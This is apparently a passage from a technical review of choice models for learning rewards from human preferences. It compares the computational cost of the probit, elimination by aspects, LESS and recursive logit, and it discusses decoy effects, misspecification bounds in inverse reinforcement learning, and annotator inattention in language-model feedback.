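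In a smaller test with three options and 5,000 choices, the speed advantage disappeared.

| Method | Time | Typical error in the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 4.4 minutes | 0.009 |
| Earlier variational method | 3.8 minutes | 0.066 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 9.1 minutes | 0.034 |

The new method's error is much smaller than its standard errors, which are around 0.05, so luck may explain part of its lead in accuracy. The method also gives only point estimates, so Kim and colleagues have to refit the model many times on resampled data to measure the uncertainty of those estimates.

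Huch and Keane do most of the computation before any data arrive. They train a neural network, called an emulator, to compute choice probabilities from any set of average rewards and any covariance matrix. Each training example uses a million simulated choices, but researchers can reuse the trained network for different datasets and reward functions. One evaluation takes a number of operations proportional to m². In simulations with three, five and ten options, the emulator's estimation error was equal to or lower than the GHK simulator's for the same amount of computation. But the emulator's approximation errors do not average out over a large dataset. For the usual standard errors to be valid, the average error in the log-likelihood must shrink faster than one over the number of choices.

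Huch and Keane also provide evidence that the extra computation can be worthwhile. In data on households' laundry detergent purchases, they strongly rejected mixed logit's assumption that each person obeys IIA on any one occasion, even after allowing for rich differences between households. Correlating the noise materially changed their predictions of which products people would switch to.

Another way to avoid large integrals is to fit three options at a time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues combine roughly n² such fits for n items, instead of fitting all of the roughly n³ possible triples.

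### Elimination by aspects

In its general form, elimination by aspects can need 2^m − 2 weights for m options, or about a million for 20 options. Calculating the choice probabilities also takes a lot of computation, because each one depends on the probabilities in smaller sets. Even a program that stores every result for reuse may have to work through almost every subset of the options.

A preference tree removes both problems. It needs at most 2m − 2 weights for m options, or 38 for 20 options, and computing an option's probability takes a single pass along the forks.

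If aspects are defined by features, such as "costs less than $20", then 20 aspects need only 20 weights, however many options there are. Computation can still be slow, because different orders of elimination can leave a huge number of different sets of options. One shortcut, based on Kohli and Jedidi's version of the model, is to draw random rankings of the aspects and record which option survives each one. This is simple and fast, but it estimates probabilities by counting wins, so the estimates have the same jumps and zeros as those from the simplest probit simulator.

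Pairwise comparisons need none of this, and the attribute rule needs only one term for each attribute of each option, even in large sets.

### Pairwise similarities in LESS

LESS compares every pair of trajectories in the choice set. A sample of 1,000 trajectories has 499,500 distinct pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare in a fraction of a second. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the bank of 50,000 trajectories that Merker and colleagues used would have about 1.25 billion pairs.

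Similarity in Bobu and colleagues' formula does not depend on the reward, so a robot can calculate the densities of 1,000 trajectories once and reuse them for every candidate reward. Testing 1,000 candidates takes a million exponentials under the Boltzmann model. LESS takes the same million plus half a million similarities, one for each pair of trajectories, which adds roughly 50 percent to the work. That percentage falls as the number of candidates grows.

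LESS can't reuse its densities if a neural network learns the features and the reward together, because every update to the features changes the densities. A new starting point or obstacle also requires a new sample. C-logit and plain path-size logit can reuse their corrections for different rewards, since road overlap doesn't depend on the reward. Adaptive path-size logit can't, because it requires a new search for the corrections for each candidate reward.

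### When there are too many trajectories to list

For trajectories, the sum over all alternatives is a bigger problem than similarity, and the Boltzmann model also requires this sum. If each of a robot arm's seven joints can take ten positions at each of ten moments, there are 10^70 possible sequences, which is why Bobu and colleagues worked with random samples.

Dividing each trajectory's exponentiated reward by q, the probability of sampling it, corrects for the sampler's bias in the Boltzmann model. LESS makes a similar correction without requiring q, because frequently sampled trajectories have a high density in the sample. But both models still take the logarithm of an estimated sum, so small samples bias the likelihood, as they do in the probit.

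An incomplete list of options can badly distort the inferred reward. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travelers on a small network with 15 routes and a true weight of −2 on travel time. When they fitted Boltzmann models with lists of only five or eight routes, the optimizer failed to converge and the estimated weights were positive, which would mean that people prefer longer trips. They had added a missing route to the list only when a traveler took it, so in the data travelers chose that route every time it was available. The estimate was −2.06 with 12 routes and −2.15 with all 15. A robot that adds a person's demonstration to a small random sample of trajectories may run a similar risk.

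In a second test, the travelers never considered the three worst routes, but including them did no harm because they added almost nothing to the sum. Near-duplicates of a good route would add more. Zimmermann and Frejinger also note that correcting for sampling gives sound estimates of the reward but doesn't resolve how to predict choices from a sampled list.

Dynamic programming avoids listing every route by working backward from the destination. A trip with 30 forks in a row and two roads at each has more than a billion routes but only 60 roads. Recursive logit needs just 30 log-sums to cover all the routes. A network with loops has no last fork to start from, so the computer solves the model's linear equations instead.

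This method requires the total reward to be a sum of single-step rewards and the number of states to be manageable. A grid with ten positions for each of seven joints has 10 million states, and adding ten speeds per joint raises this to 100 trillion. Robotics researchers therefore often have to sample even when the reward is such a sum.

Among the similarity-aware models, nested, cross-nested and mixed recursive logit still use the recursion, as do Link Size and choice aversion. LESS, C-logit and path-size logit need a list of complete paths, because each path's discount depends on how it compares with every other path, and that comparison doesn't split into separate terms for each step. Perturbed utility needs neither a list nor a recursion.

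The nested and cross-nested versions of recursive logit keep the recursion but take longer to compute. Their equations for the values are no longer linear, so a computer has to solve them by repeated approximation. On a bicycle network with 42,384 links, Zimmermann and Frejinger report one hour to estimate recursive logit and 336 hours, or two weeks, to estimate the nested version, which had only one more parameter. On the Borlänge car network of 7,459 links, the nested version took 30 hours, the cross-nested one 72 and the mixed one between 72 and 120. These times also depend on the hardware and the programming.

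Sampling also cut the time needed to estimate a mixed model to three hours on a network of daily activities with millions of links. The estimated model could then predict choices link by link without a list. Zimmermann and Frejinger say that sampling gives unbiased estimates for recursive logit and its mixed version, but nobody had extended this result to the more complex recursive models.

### Comparison of the models

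The table shows the computation each model needs for one choice among m options, where R is the number of random draws. The last column covers the case where there are too many trajectories to list. This rarely happens with feedback on language models, because annotators choose from a short list. With five answers and 100 draws, the GHK simulator evaluates the normal curve 400 times, which takes negligible computation compared with running a large neural network to score the answers.

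| Model | Work for one choice | Too many trajectories to list |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model | m exponentials | Recursion with linear equations |
| Nested logit | m exponentials and a log-sum per group | Recursion with non-linear equations |
| Cross-nested logit | Up to m exponentials per group | Recursion with non-linear equations |
| Mixed logit | R·m exponentials | Recursion, repeated for each draw |
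| Probit, GHK simulator | About R·m² operations, plus factoring the covariance matrix | Needs listed or sampled paths |
| Probit, trained emulator | About m² operations | Needs listed or sampled paths |
| Elimination by aspects, general | Up to about 2^m smaller choice sets | Needs listed or sampled paths |
| Elimination by aspects, tree | At most 2m − 2 branches | Needs listed or sampled paths |
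| Attribute rule | One term per attribute of each option | Needs listed or sampled paths |
| LESS | m exponentials, after about m²/2 similarities calculated once | Needs listed or sampled paths |
| C-logit, path-size logit | m exponentials, after calculating the overlaps once | Needs listed or sampled paths |
| Adaptive path-size logit | Repeated passes over all m options for each candidate reward | Needs listed or sampled paths |

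## When the similarity assumption is wrong

Most of the corrections described so far lower an option's probability when other options resemble it. They improve the inferred reward only if people's choices follow this pattern. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, each choice model reduced accuracy when it was the wrong one.

### When a similar option helps its neighbor

In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto reported that an inferior option can make people more likely to choose the option it resembles. Suppose people are choosing between a cheap apartment far from work and an expensive one nearby. Adding a third apartment that is as far away as the cheap one but costs slightly more makes the cheap one more popular, even though hardly anyone chooses the third. Researchers call this the attraction effect. As in the frog experiment, the inferior option is the decoy, the option it resembles is the target,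 and the remaining one is the competitor.

If adding the decoy raises the target's share, the choices violate regularity, which rules out every random utility model, including the correlated probit, elimination by aspects, and nested logit with λ between 0 and 1. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) recount in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that, after Tversky's experiments had cast doubt on IIA, Luce observed that regularity was the one axiom of rational choice no data had yet violated. The 1982 study then found choices that violated it.

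A shift in relative shares is weaker evidence. Suppose the target and competitor each get half the choices, and adding the decoy changes the shares to 50 percent for the target, 40 for the competitor and 10 for the decoy. The target now gets 56 percent of the choices that go to the original two options, but its own share has not risen, so regularity holds. A random utility model could explain these figures if the decoy mainly competed with the competitor. In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac (2023) analyzed the two measures separately in a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. Adding an option robustly changed the relative shares of the others, but the attraction effect changed absolute shares only weakly. The evidence against regularity is therefore weaker than the evidence against IIA.

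Even a relative shift toward the target is a problem for reward inference, because a similarity discount predicts a shift away from it. In one of Rath and colleagues' experiments, 42 students chose among three star-like shapes, looking for the one that would need the least extra sand to become a square. The researchers designed the target and the competitor to be equally attractive. The target received 53.7 percent of the choices that went to either of these two. The table shows the advantage that different models would infer for the target from this percentage.

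| Model | Inferred advantage of the target (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann model | 0.15 |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5, decoy chosen a tenth as often as the target | 0.20 |
| LESS, similarity of 0.5 between target and decoy | 0.55 |

All three models overrate the target. LESS overrates it most because it counts every neighbor in full, even one that people rarely choose. Nested logit's error is only slightly larger than the Boltzmann model's because a rarely chosen decoy adds little to its group's value.

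### Where the attraction effect appears and disappears

Researchers have found the attraction effect in choices among consumer goods and gambles, and in several animal species besides frogs, but they have also often failed to find it. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. One study found no effect when people chose between pictures of apples and oranges, with a moldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Another found none when people chose among films by title. Some experiments have even found repulsion, where the decoy makes people more likely to choose the competitor.

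Hasan and colleagues then varied the presentation, using a design fixed in advance, and found a robust attraction effect across conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics, but not on whether the layout made it easier to compare the options one attribute at a time. Earlier experiments had suggested that layout could make the effect vanish.

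Rath and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the failures: a decoy helps the target, they argue, only if people can easily see that the target is better than the decoy but cannot easily see that the competitor is. In pairwise tests with the star shapes, people were 18 percentage points more accurate when comparing the decoy with the target than with the competitor. With rectangles, which earlier studies had used, the difference was only 8.5 points. An experiment with three rectangles arranged in a triangle, as in an earlier study that had found repulsion, showed no overall effect in either direction.

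Decoy effects also depend on experience. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, a study of British wine purchases, found that buyers favored wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and the preference was stronger when this was true of a larger share of the alternatives. Frequent buyers showed far less of this bias. If the same holds for feedback on AI systems, a decoy would sway experienced annotators less than new ones.

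None of these studies asked people to judge robot trajectories or long written answers. The closest evidence for trajectories comes from motor planning, which *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists among the areas where researchers have found the effect. The evidence for text is mixed, since some studies that Hasan and colleagues review found the effect with qualitative descriptions and others did not. Lists of model-written answers could easily contain decoys, such as a copy of a good answer with an obvious mistake added. Whether the copy would make people more or less likely to choose the good answer is an open question.

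### Models that depend on the other options

In a context-dependent model, an option's appeal depends on what else is available. Hasan and colleagues describe a leading example, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, in which a person compares each option with every other one and adds up the results, giving more weight to comparisons between similar options. Suppose the target and competitor are equally good and the decoy is worse than both by 1. If the comparison between target and decoy has a weight of 0.9 and the one between competitor and decoy has a weight of 0.2, the target gains 0.9 and the competitor gains 0.2, so the target looks better than the competitor.

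Such a model could in principle remove the decoy's influence from the inferred reward, but the researcher would first have to know the weights. According to Hasan and colleagues, existing models do not predict how the effect depends on presentation. Cai and Pleskac found in simulations that leading models disagree sharply about which arrangements of options produce which effects, and nearly all experiments have used the same arrangement. A researcher therefore cannot apply a model fitted to choices between apartments to choices between robot movements.

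Shubatt and Yang derive the ease of each comparison from its tradeoffs, which leaves less to estimate. In their model, as in the Bayesian probit, a decoy that is easy to compare with the target but hard to compare with the competitor favors the target. The model explained 70 percent of the predictable variation in pairwise choices among goods with several attributes. This result is encouraging for predicting choices, but they did not test whether the model recovers an unknown reward from choices with decoys.

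The attraction effect may also be partly reasonable. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that the effect appears in proportion to how well the manipulated feature predicts the outcome people care about. If being better than a similar option usually indicates quality, it makes sense to rely on that comparison when the options are otherwise hard to judge. A reward learner would then be wrong to treat the whole shift in choices as noise.

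### Trajectories that look alike only to the robot

The laptop example in the discussion of LESS showed a different error, which arises when the robot lacks a feature that separates two trajectories. The error grows if the person also cares about that feature. Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup of coffee to the left of a monitor (A) or to the right (B or B'). B and B' follow the same path, but B' keeps the cup upright, while A and B tilt it slightly. The person values A and B at 0 and B' at 1, treats all three as separate options and follows the Boltzmann model. The person therefore chooses A and B 21 percent of the time each, and B' 58 percent.

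The robot has no feature for tilt, so it has to give B and B' the same reward. The right-hand path accounts for 79 percent of the choices. If the robot uses LESS and treats B and B' as duplicates, it infers that the right-hand path is better than A by

ln(0.79 / 0.21) = 1.31,

which is more than even B' is worth. The Boltzmann model also lacks the tilt feature but counts two trajectories on the right, so it infers 1.31 − ln 2 = 0.62. Because the robot cannot tell the two trajectories apart, it will tilt the cup about half the time, and the path is then worth 0.5 on average. With LESS, the robot would give up as much as 1.31 units of other reward for it.

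If the person treats the trajectories as separate options but LESS treats them as duplicates, LESS assigns the group a reward equal to its log-sum value, which always exceeds the reward of its best member. The Boltzmann model's estimate always lies between the rewards of the best and worst members.

Adding the missing feature is not enough if its scale is too small. Suppose the robot can measure tilt but still gives B and B' a similarity of 0.9. LESS then correctly finds that B' is better than B by 1, but it overrates both by ln 1.9, or 0.64, compared with A. The Boltzmann model would get all three rewards right.

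Short clips of behavior create the same difficulty even when the robot knows every feature that determines the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider a task in which every step costs 1. A clip of two steps toward the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results, this is

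regret = V(start) − ( rewards in the clip + V(end) ),

where V is the total reward still available from a position if one acts as well as possible. If the goal is five steps away, the clip that moves toward it has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the one that moves away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 percent of the time.

In Knox and colleagues' data from people judging clips of a driving task on a grid, the regret model predicted preferences better than the standard model and led to better behavior. A similarity measure based only on the rewards within a clip would therefore group together clips that people see as very different. The problem is smaller for complete demonstrations, because the two models make the same predictions when trajectories share a starting point, run until the task ends and involve no chance.

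A natural response is to learn similarity from people's judgments, as SIRL does. But people might judge B and B' to be similar because both pass to the right of the monitor, even if they care a great deal about the tilt. A more direct check is to remove B' and see what people choose. The robot that used LESS without a tilt feature predicts that people will choose B over A 79 percent of the time, while the person in the example would choose each half the time.

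Learning the reward and the whole choice model together from the same behavior is riskier. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation will always have degenerate solutions available. For example, someone who always chooses A may want A, or may want to avoid A but consistently choose badly. To tell such explanations apart, the researcher needs an assumption or evidence from outside the choices.

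### How far an error in the choice model reaches the reward

For near-duplicates, the size of the error follows directly from nested logit. Suppose people treat n equally good near-duplicates according to a dissimilarity parameter λ, but the researcher uses the value λ̂. The researcher then infers that A is better than each of them by

(λ̂ − λ) · ln n.

The Boltzmann model sets λ̂ to 1, so if λ is 0 and n is 2, the formula gives A the false advantage of 0.69. Setting λ̂ to 0.5 halves the error, so a partly accurate correction still helps, as long as the researcher has grouped the right options. Correcting too much gives A a false disadvantage, as when a researcher applies a full discount to people who treat every option separately.

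Reward inference is not always this robust to errors in the human model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that in tasks with continuous actions, for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a true model of the person that is almost identical to the assumed one but leads to a very different reward. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters can be more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two candidate sets of parameters.

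In Hong and colleagues' example, actions are numbered from 0 to 1 and the reward depends on one unknown number, θ. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are vastly more likely to choose an action in an extremely narrow band around the one in the dataset. Because the band is so narrow, this true model and the Boltzmann model can assign almost the same probabilities overall. But an action in the band is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001 only under the true model. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the example changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions the researcher happened to observe.

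They also proved a reassuring result for smoother models. It requires the log probability of every action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that its curvature is at least some number c > 0 everywhere. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (KL divergence between the true and assumed models),

with the divergence averaged over the situations that the person actually encounters. In the A, B, B' example, the KL divergence between the true shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and the Boltzmann shares of one third each is 0.059. If the researcher knows that B and B' are equally good and that their reward differs from A's by at most 1, c is 0.13, and the bound limits the error to 0.95. The actual error is 0.69. With ten near-duplicates, the divergence rises to 0.55, so many near-duplicates make the Boltzmann model badly wrong, and a guarantee for small modeling errors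 offers little comfort.

Hong and colleagues' experiments supported the optimistic result. They simulated people who didn't plan far enough ahead or overestimated their control, and collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. As the assumed model moved closer to the players' actual behavior, the error in the inferred reward fell without sudden jumps. The experiments covered mistakes in planning and control, but did not test whether people treat similar options as one.

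Ignoring a known bias can make reward inference worse. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann choice. Using the wrong model harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an error in the choice model is certain to be harmless. They proved that, given unlimited data, inference with the Boltzmann model finds the right optimal behavior exactly when people are most likely to take the best actions, whatever the other probabilities are. Near-duplicates can break this condition. In Xu and colleagues' example of political commentary, two similar answers split the majority's picks, so the third answer was chosen most often.

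The condition for recovering the correct ranking of all possible behavior, not only the best behavior, is much stricter. The person must follow the Boltzmann model exactly, and the researcher can be wrong only about β.

Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an arbitrarily small change in behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This holds for any model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. For example, if A is better than B by 0.01, people following the Boltzmann model choose A 50.25 percent of the time. Changing that to 49.75 percent reverses the inferred preference.

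This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound because the two papers measure errors differently. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the inferred gap has changed by only 0.02. Skalse and Abate ignore the overall scale of the reward and compare how two reward functions rank behavior, so they count a reversal as the largest possible error. Their measure suits a robot that will maximize the inferred reward however small the differences are. In this example, though, the wrong option gives the person only 0.01 less reward. The false advantage from near-duplicates is more dangerous because it can be large even when people have no preference.

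### Even splits that hide a difference

An even split between two answers may also mean that people failed to notice an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a pairwise choice as

log odds = η + β·Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, and η is a default tendency, such as favoring the first answer. β measures how much attention the person gives to this comparison, so it can differ from pair to pair. A split near 50 percent can mean that either Δ or β is small.

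Unequal attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B 1 and C 0. Because A's strengths are hard to see, people choose it only 60 percent of the time over either B or C, while they choose B over C 88 percent of the time. The majority is right in every pair. But a Boltzmann model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives rewards of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, so it ranks B first. The high rate at which people choose B over C raises B's reward more than the smaller majority for A over B lowers it.

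Someone using a similarity model could mistake inattention for similarity. In the correlated probit, two options with correlated noise are easy to compare, so a high correlation has much the same effect as a high β. The probit cannot fit Xing's example exactly, because the choices violate moderate transitivity, which requires people to choose A over C more than 60 percent of the time. If that figure were 65 percent, the probit could fit all three results exactly. In the fitted model, B and C would be similar, and the gap between them would be at most 0.8 times the gap between A and B, although the true gaps are equal. The model would still rank the three options in the right order, with A first.

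The mistake is worse when two answers look alike and one contains a hidden flaw. Suppose B and B' are medical answers worded identically except that B' gives a dangerous dose. Annotators who skim them treat them as interchangeable, and their choices exactly match those in the A, B, B' example. LESS and nested logit would remove A's false advantage but would also rate B' as highly as B.

Nested logit can even be less accurate than the Boltzmann model. Suppose the true difference between B and B' is 2, but attention is so low (β = 0.1) that people choose B only 55 percent of the time. The Boltzmann model infers a difference of 0.2. Nested logit with λ = 0.25 infers a difference of only 0.05, because it assumes that people can easily tell similar options apart.

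Low attention also makes feedback less informative. By Xing's bound, identifying the better of two answers with at most a 5 percent chance of error requires at least 82 labels in this case, compared with at least 2 if β were 1. If people lean toward the worse answer by default, more labels may only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

Xing tested the Boltzmann model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The test uses Luce's Product Rule, which implies that the log odds around any cycle of comparisons sum to zero. After removing ties and pairs with few votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds, compared with about 2.5 percent expected by chance (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores can fully explain these votes.

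The misfit was small, at roughly 0.0013 bits per comparison after a correction for chance, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The test also doesn't identify the cause. Xing notes that cycles can also come from combining different prompts and annotators, and a correlated probit can produce them too. Some of the largest cycles involved closely related versions of language models, which is consistent with an effect of similarity, but each was small enough to be due to chance.

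Response times might help to distinguish true ties from inattention. In an experiment on judging the angles of bars, with 25 participants and 31,854 choices, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But someone who never notices that one answer gives the wrong dose will probably take as long as someone facing a true tie. It would be better to highlight the words that differ between two similar answers and ask again. If people then clearly prefer one answer, the earlier even split came from inattention.

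### Testing before choosing a model

A researcher can learn which kind of model to use by offering some people only A and B, and offering others A, B and a third option that resembles B. The table shows how to interpret the result.

| B's odds against A | B's own share | Models that can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | Falls | Boltzmann model |
| Fall | Falls | Nested logit, correlated probit, elimination by aspects, LESS |
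| Rise | Falls or stays the same | Random utility models in which the new option competes mainly with A; context-dependent models |
| Rise | Rises | Context-dependent models, but no random utility model |

The third option should vary in quality, because an option similar to B and equally good tends to take choices from B (the similarity effect), while a similar but clearly inferior one may lead people to choose B more often (the attraction effect). Hasan and colleagues cite studies in which the attraction effect was weaker where the similarity effect was stronger, so a result for one kind of third option does not carry over to the other.

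Large similarity effects can be detected with few choices. If A and B are equally popular on their own and the third option is a perfect duplicate of B, about 70 choices of A or B from the larger set give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in their relative popularity at the usual 5 percent level. Detecting a shift as small as the one in the star experiment takes about 1,400 such choices.

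Pairwise data allow only the cycle test, which can miss near-duplicates. If the reward will be learned from people's choices from lists, the researcher should therefore run the test on lists. For trajectories, this means asking people to choose from a few displayed movements.
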